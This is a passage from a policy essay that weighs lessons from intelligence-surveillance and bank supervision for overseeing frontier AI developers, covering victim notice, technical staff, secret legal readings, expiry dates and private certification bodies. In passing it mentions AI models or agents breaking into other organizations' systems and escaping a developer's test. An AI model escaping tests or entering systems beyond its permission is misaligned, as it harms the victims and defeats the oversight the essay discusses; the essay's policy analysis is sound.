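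The notification reform suits AI break-ins well. Anthropic's records showed whose systems its models had entered, and the two organizations it contacted before publishing had not noticed the break-ins. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state but not to the victim, so a duty to notify victims would close a gap.

Notifying the people affected does not suit the risk of a future disaster. The developer would have to tell everyone about the same small extra risk, and most of them could do nothing about it.

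Compensation has a similar limit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), cites estimates that only about half the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the victims. The figure is about 85 per cent for the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people from a fund. But that programme deals with rare injuries to individual patients, and officials can list the reactions that each vaccine is known to cause. The hypothetical disaster described earlier caused $130 billion in damages, and investigators might struggle to trace such an event to a particular model. After a much larger disaster, there may be nobody left to pay compensation or claim it.

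Notice and compensation are therefore worth copying for identifiable victims, but they largely fail for the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws mainly address.

### Engineers, opponents and published law

The advice to employ technical staff carries over, and it applies more strongly to AI than to surveillance because a regulator's engineers could test a released model without the developer's help. The surveillance court's judges had lawyers to help them but no engineers who could examine the NSA's systems, so they were poorly placed to ask how the alert list worked. The same thing can happen whenever overseers without technical expertise supervise technical work, as is plainly the case with AI. But engineers also need access to the particular system they are overseeing. The NSA had plenty of engineers, and they still did not prevent the mistake.

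Hearing opposing arguments in closed hearings can also change the outcome. In 2015 Congress told the surveillance court to hear from outside lawyers (*amici curiae*, or "friends of the court") in important cases. In 2018 they argued that the FBI had to keep separate records of its searches for Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and an appeals court upheld that part of his ruling in 2019. Ordinary lawsuits against AI developers already have two sides, so this lesson matters only where the government reviews models in secret. In those reviews, the developer wants to release the model and officials may want to use it, so there may be no one to argue against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally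 funded research centres check the assessments, because they do not depend on developers for money. However, they do depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Their job would also be to check the assessments, not to argue against a release, so someone should be given that role too.

The case for publishing legal interpretations comes from the phone-records programme, which relied on a secret reading of the word "relevant". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first fully explained why the programme was lawful in its *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), seven years after the programme began. Publication then became faster for a while. *Appendix of Amicus Laura Donohue* (Donohue, 2018) includes an index showing that the government released an April 2017 opinion after 15 days, while Bates's had taken almost two years. The overdue ruling of March 2026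 suggests that the improvement did not last. Most AI law is public, but the lesson applies directly to the federal testing framework, which is not, and to developers' own readings of the law. OpenAI decided privately that its agents' use of the German wiki was not a security incident, and each developer can decide for itself what "extensive" internal use means. Regulators could publish their answers to such questions without revealing anything about a model.

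### Insiders and expiry dates

Protected channels for insiders fail when the recipient cannot or will not act. The channels open to Snowden, for example, led to committees that already knew about the programme. An AI researcher faces a similar problem if the only official who may receive a complaint cannot tell whether a safety test was adequate. The lesson may matter more for AI, since staff are often the only people who could expose a lie about an unreleased model. Legislators should consider who receives a complaint as carefully as who may make one.

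Expiry dates are harder to copy. When a surveillance power is about to expire, the agency must come back and explain why it still needs the power. The government's disclosure about bundled messages in 2011 came during a yearly renewal. Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the law behind it was expiring. (The expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 had less effect, because the surveillance continues under a court order.)

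This pressure exists because the agency loses powers if the legislature does not act. An AI developer needs no special power from the legislature to train a model. If a law restricting developers had an expiry date, they would gain from inaction, and their lobbyists would only have to delay its renewal. Expiry dates still suit the government's powers over AI, such as the power to stop a model by letter, and would suit developers' licences if a legislature ever created them.

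### Waiting for a scandal

Congress created its intelligence committees and ended the bulk collection of phone records only after scandals. Legislators have little to gain from supervising a secret body before the public is angry. Preparing proposals and waiting for the next scandal, as some people therefore recommend, can work only if the scandal comes to light and the damage is small enough that reform can still help. Surveillance met both conditions, since the scandals became public and Congress could still order an end to the bulk collection in 2015.

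Some AI incidents also meet these conditions. For example, Hugging Face rebuilt its servers, and OpenAI then asked California for a tougher law. But nobody can recall stolen model weights once copies have spread, or a virus once it is spreading between people.

Some invented numbers show what waiting involves. Suppose that a smaller accident happens on average once in 10 years, and an irreversible disaster of the same kind once in 1,000 years. If they happen independently, the chance that an accident comes first is

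0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 99 per cent.

That sounds reassuring. But suppose that only 1 accident in 100 leads to a reform that would have prevented the disaster. Useful reforms then arrive once in 1,000 years on average, and the chance that reform comes before the disaster is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.001) = 50 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that Congress acts at once, which would be unusual.

Legislators will probably wait for a scandal before reforming AI oversight, as they did with intelligence agencies, but relying on that pattern is unsafe. If the first scandal involves irreversible harm, the usual sequence of exposure, hearings and reform may never start. Legislators could instead decide in advance what a near miss will trigger, such as a pause in testing agents with internet access after any escape. California did the opposite when it narrowed some of SB 53's incident categories to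 events that result in harm.

| Lesson | Cause of the surveillance failure | Fit with AI developers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not depend on self-reports | The court had to trust the NSA's account of its own systems | Close for unreleased models, looser for released ones | Holds |
| Notify and compensate victims | Victims did not know about the surveillance | Close for break-ins, but a future disaster has no known victims | Largely fails |
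| Employ technical staff | Judges could not examine the systems | Close, and engineers can test released models themselves | Holds more strongly |
| Appoint an opponent in closed hearings | The court usually heard only the government | Close only in secret government reviews | Holds for those reviews |
| Publish legal interpretations | A secret reading of the law hid the programme's scope | Close for the federal framework and for developers' readings of their duties | Holds where rules are secret |
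| Protect insiders' channels | Complaints went to officials who already knew | Close, especially for unreleased models | Holds |
| Put expiry dates on powers | Agencies could keep powers without justifying them again | Developers need no such powers | Reverses for AI laws, holds for government powers |
| Wait for a scandal | Legislators had little reason to act sooner | Some disasters would leave nothing to reform | Likely as a forecast, unsafe as a plan |

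### Bank supervision as a closer precedent

Banks may be a better comparison for frontier AI developers than intelligence agencies. Like AI developers, they are private companies that do complicated work, and their mistakes can hurt people who never dealt with them. Government supervisors look inside banks continuously and can press for changes even when one has broken no rule.

Bank supervisors work in confidence, and a bank generally may not publish its supervisors' findings, so the public sees little of the process. But this secrecy is weaker than in surveillance. An American judge can order disclosure of supervisory documents if a litigant's need is strong enough, which a judge cannot do when the state secrets privilege applies.

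*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Peter Wills, proposes the same approach for AI. Wills defines supervision as the power to gather information that a company would not publish, together with discretion over what to do about it. Under his plan, a law would prohibit activities such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would start with regular reports. If something worried them, they would ask for more documents, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

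Wills's argument depends on how little anyone knows about the risks. A legislature that wrote detailed rules now would probably get some of them wrong, and the rules would soon be outdated. Supervisors could learn about the technology first and tighten their demands later. They would also see models that a developer uses only internally, where self-reporting is weakest. In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that giving officials so much discretion is dangerous. He would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risk.

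The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes what this might look like from day to day. Supervisors could ask for a model's written reasoning, logs of its outputs and the "helpful-only" versions that developers use in tests. They would not necessarily need desks in the company's offices. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups, and the essay counts only three to six American companies at the AI frontier. With 20 people for each of six companies, at an invented cost of $400,000 a person, an AI supervisor would need

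6 × 20 × $400,000 = $48 million a year.

That is nearly five times CAISSI's budget but tiny compared with the developers' revenue. Fees on the companies could cover it, as they often do in banking.

A supervisor also has to decide which companies to watch. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose choosing them by a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, instead of the computing power used to train each model. They point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the usual computing threshold. If the law covered the company, officials could look at everything it does, including how it protects its secrets from its own staff.

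Supervision would greatly reduce the need to rely on a company's self-reports, but the essay concedes that even a large team would still depend on information the company had selected and organized. A supervisor could at least choose some logs at random and ask an engineer to explain them. If the surveillance court had been able to do that in 2006, it might have discovered the problem with the alert list within weeks.

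### Where bank supervision has failed

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic failed in the spring of 2023. They were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by assets. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that almost everyone, including the supervisors' own agencies, gave supervisors a good share of the blame. Tarullo is a former Federal Reserve governor who favours effective supervision, so his doubts about it carry some weight.

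The bank supervisors' problem was different from the surveillance court's. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had found many of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. An AI supervisor with full access to a model could fail in the same way, especially if the developer insisted that a delay would let a rival take the lead.

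Tarullo thinks such failures will recur under leaders of either party, for reasons that would mostly apply to AI too. Congress has never said how safe banks should be. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators use substitutes such as how much shareholder capital it has. Senior officials struggle to tell whether the supervisors they manage are doing good work inside a bank. If they impose standard procedures to keep control, they discourage the independent judgement that makes supervision worth having. An AI supervisor would have less information to work with, because there is no agreed measure of a model's safety.

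Political leaders can also weaken supervision without changing the law. Tarullo cites the Federal Reserve's plan, reported in October 2025, to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

Wills acknowledges further dangers. Supervisors may become too sympathetic to companies that could later employ them, or stretch their role beyond the most serious risks. Thieves may target their files. Supervisors could also use their discretion arbitrarily, which is plausible given that the Commerce Department's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and the department did not publish the evidence. A supervisor who can delay any model for almost any reason would give a vindictive government a quieter way to punish a company. Published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, though both would slow the supervisor down.

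The history of banking suggests that AI supervisors would need powers between a minor fine and a ban. After 1863, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, could close a national bank that broke the law, but had few milder penalties. Closing a bank over a small breach would have deprived a town of credit, so the Comptroller often let breaches pass. Tarullo describes how Congress later added intermediate powers, including orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. American AI oversight has a similar gap. A state can seek a fine that a large developer would hardly notice, while the Commerce Department can make a model unavailable worldwide. A supervisor could, for example, be allowed to limit a model to certain users while the company fixes a fault.

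Bank supervisors can also close a failing bank and protect its depositors, as the government did over a weekend in March 2023 to stop panic from spreading. No comparable remedy exists for a model that has escaped or a weapon that someone has already built with a model's help. An AI supervisor would therefore have to act earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a bank supervisor does.

New York is about to try a related approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the final RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules and enforce them. The department already supervises banks, so it has experience examining private companies in confidence. It was also one of Signature's supervisors. But the law relies mainly on disclosure, and it is not yet clear whether the department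 can use its rules to inspect developers or only to ask for better reports.

### Private oversight bodies

Ball would give most of the oversight work to private organizations. He thinks a single government regulator would be too slow, have too little expertise, and tend to pile up rules. Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could volunteer to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for injuries caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

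Competition would let the private bodies try different methods, including automated monitoring by AI, but it could also reward the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient body that careless developers used.

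That is a clever incentive, but it repeats the Comptroller's problem. If one body certified most of the industry, officials would hesitate to revoke its licence because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits, including the ones that had behaved well. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants it used only for serious misconduct. The commission could instead require a failing body to replace its auditors or repeat their work, which would be a more credible threat.

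Letting companies choose their overseer has gone badly before. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Licensing and audits might prevent a repeat, but the commission would need enough expertise to recognize when a certification was too generous, so the government would still need its own engineers even with a private body.

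The legal protection could also prevent families of people killed by a chatbot user from bringing the lawsuits through which they might obtain the developer's records. Ball replies that few injury cases reach trial, so courts seldom establish what happened, and that juries without technical knowledge are poorly suited to setting safety standards. Both points are fair, but a case can produce documents and testimony without a useful verdict, as Musk's did. Ball's proposal leaves companies liable for harm from their own use of a model. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into another company, as in the Hugging Face incident, the victim could still sue.

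A legislature could combine the two approaches. Private bodies may well attract better engineers than a government office, and public supervisors could use their tests. But the supervisors would still need the right to inspect the logs and run the model themselves. Without that right, the government would depend on reports from an organization the developer chose.
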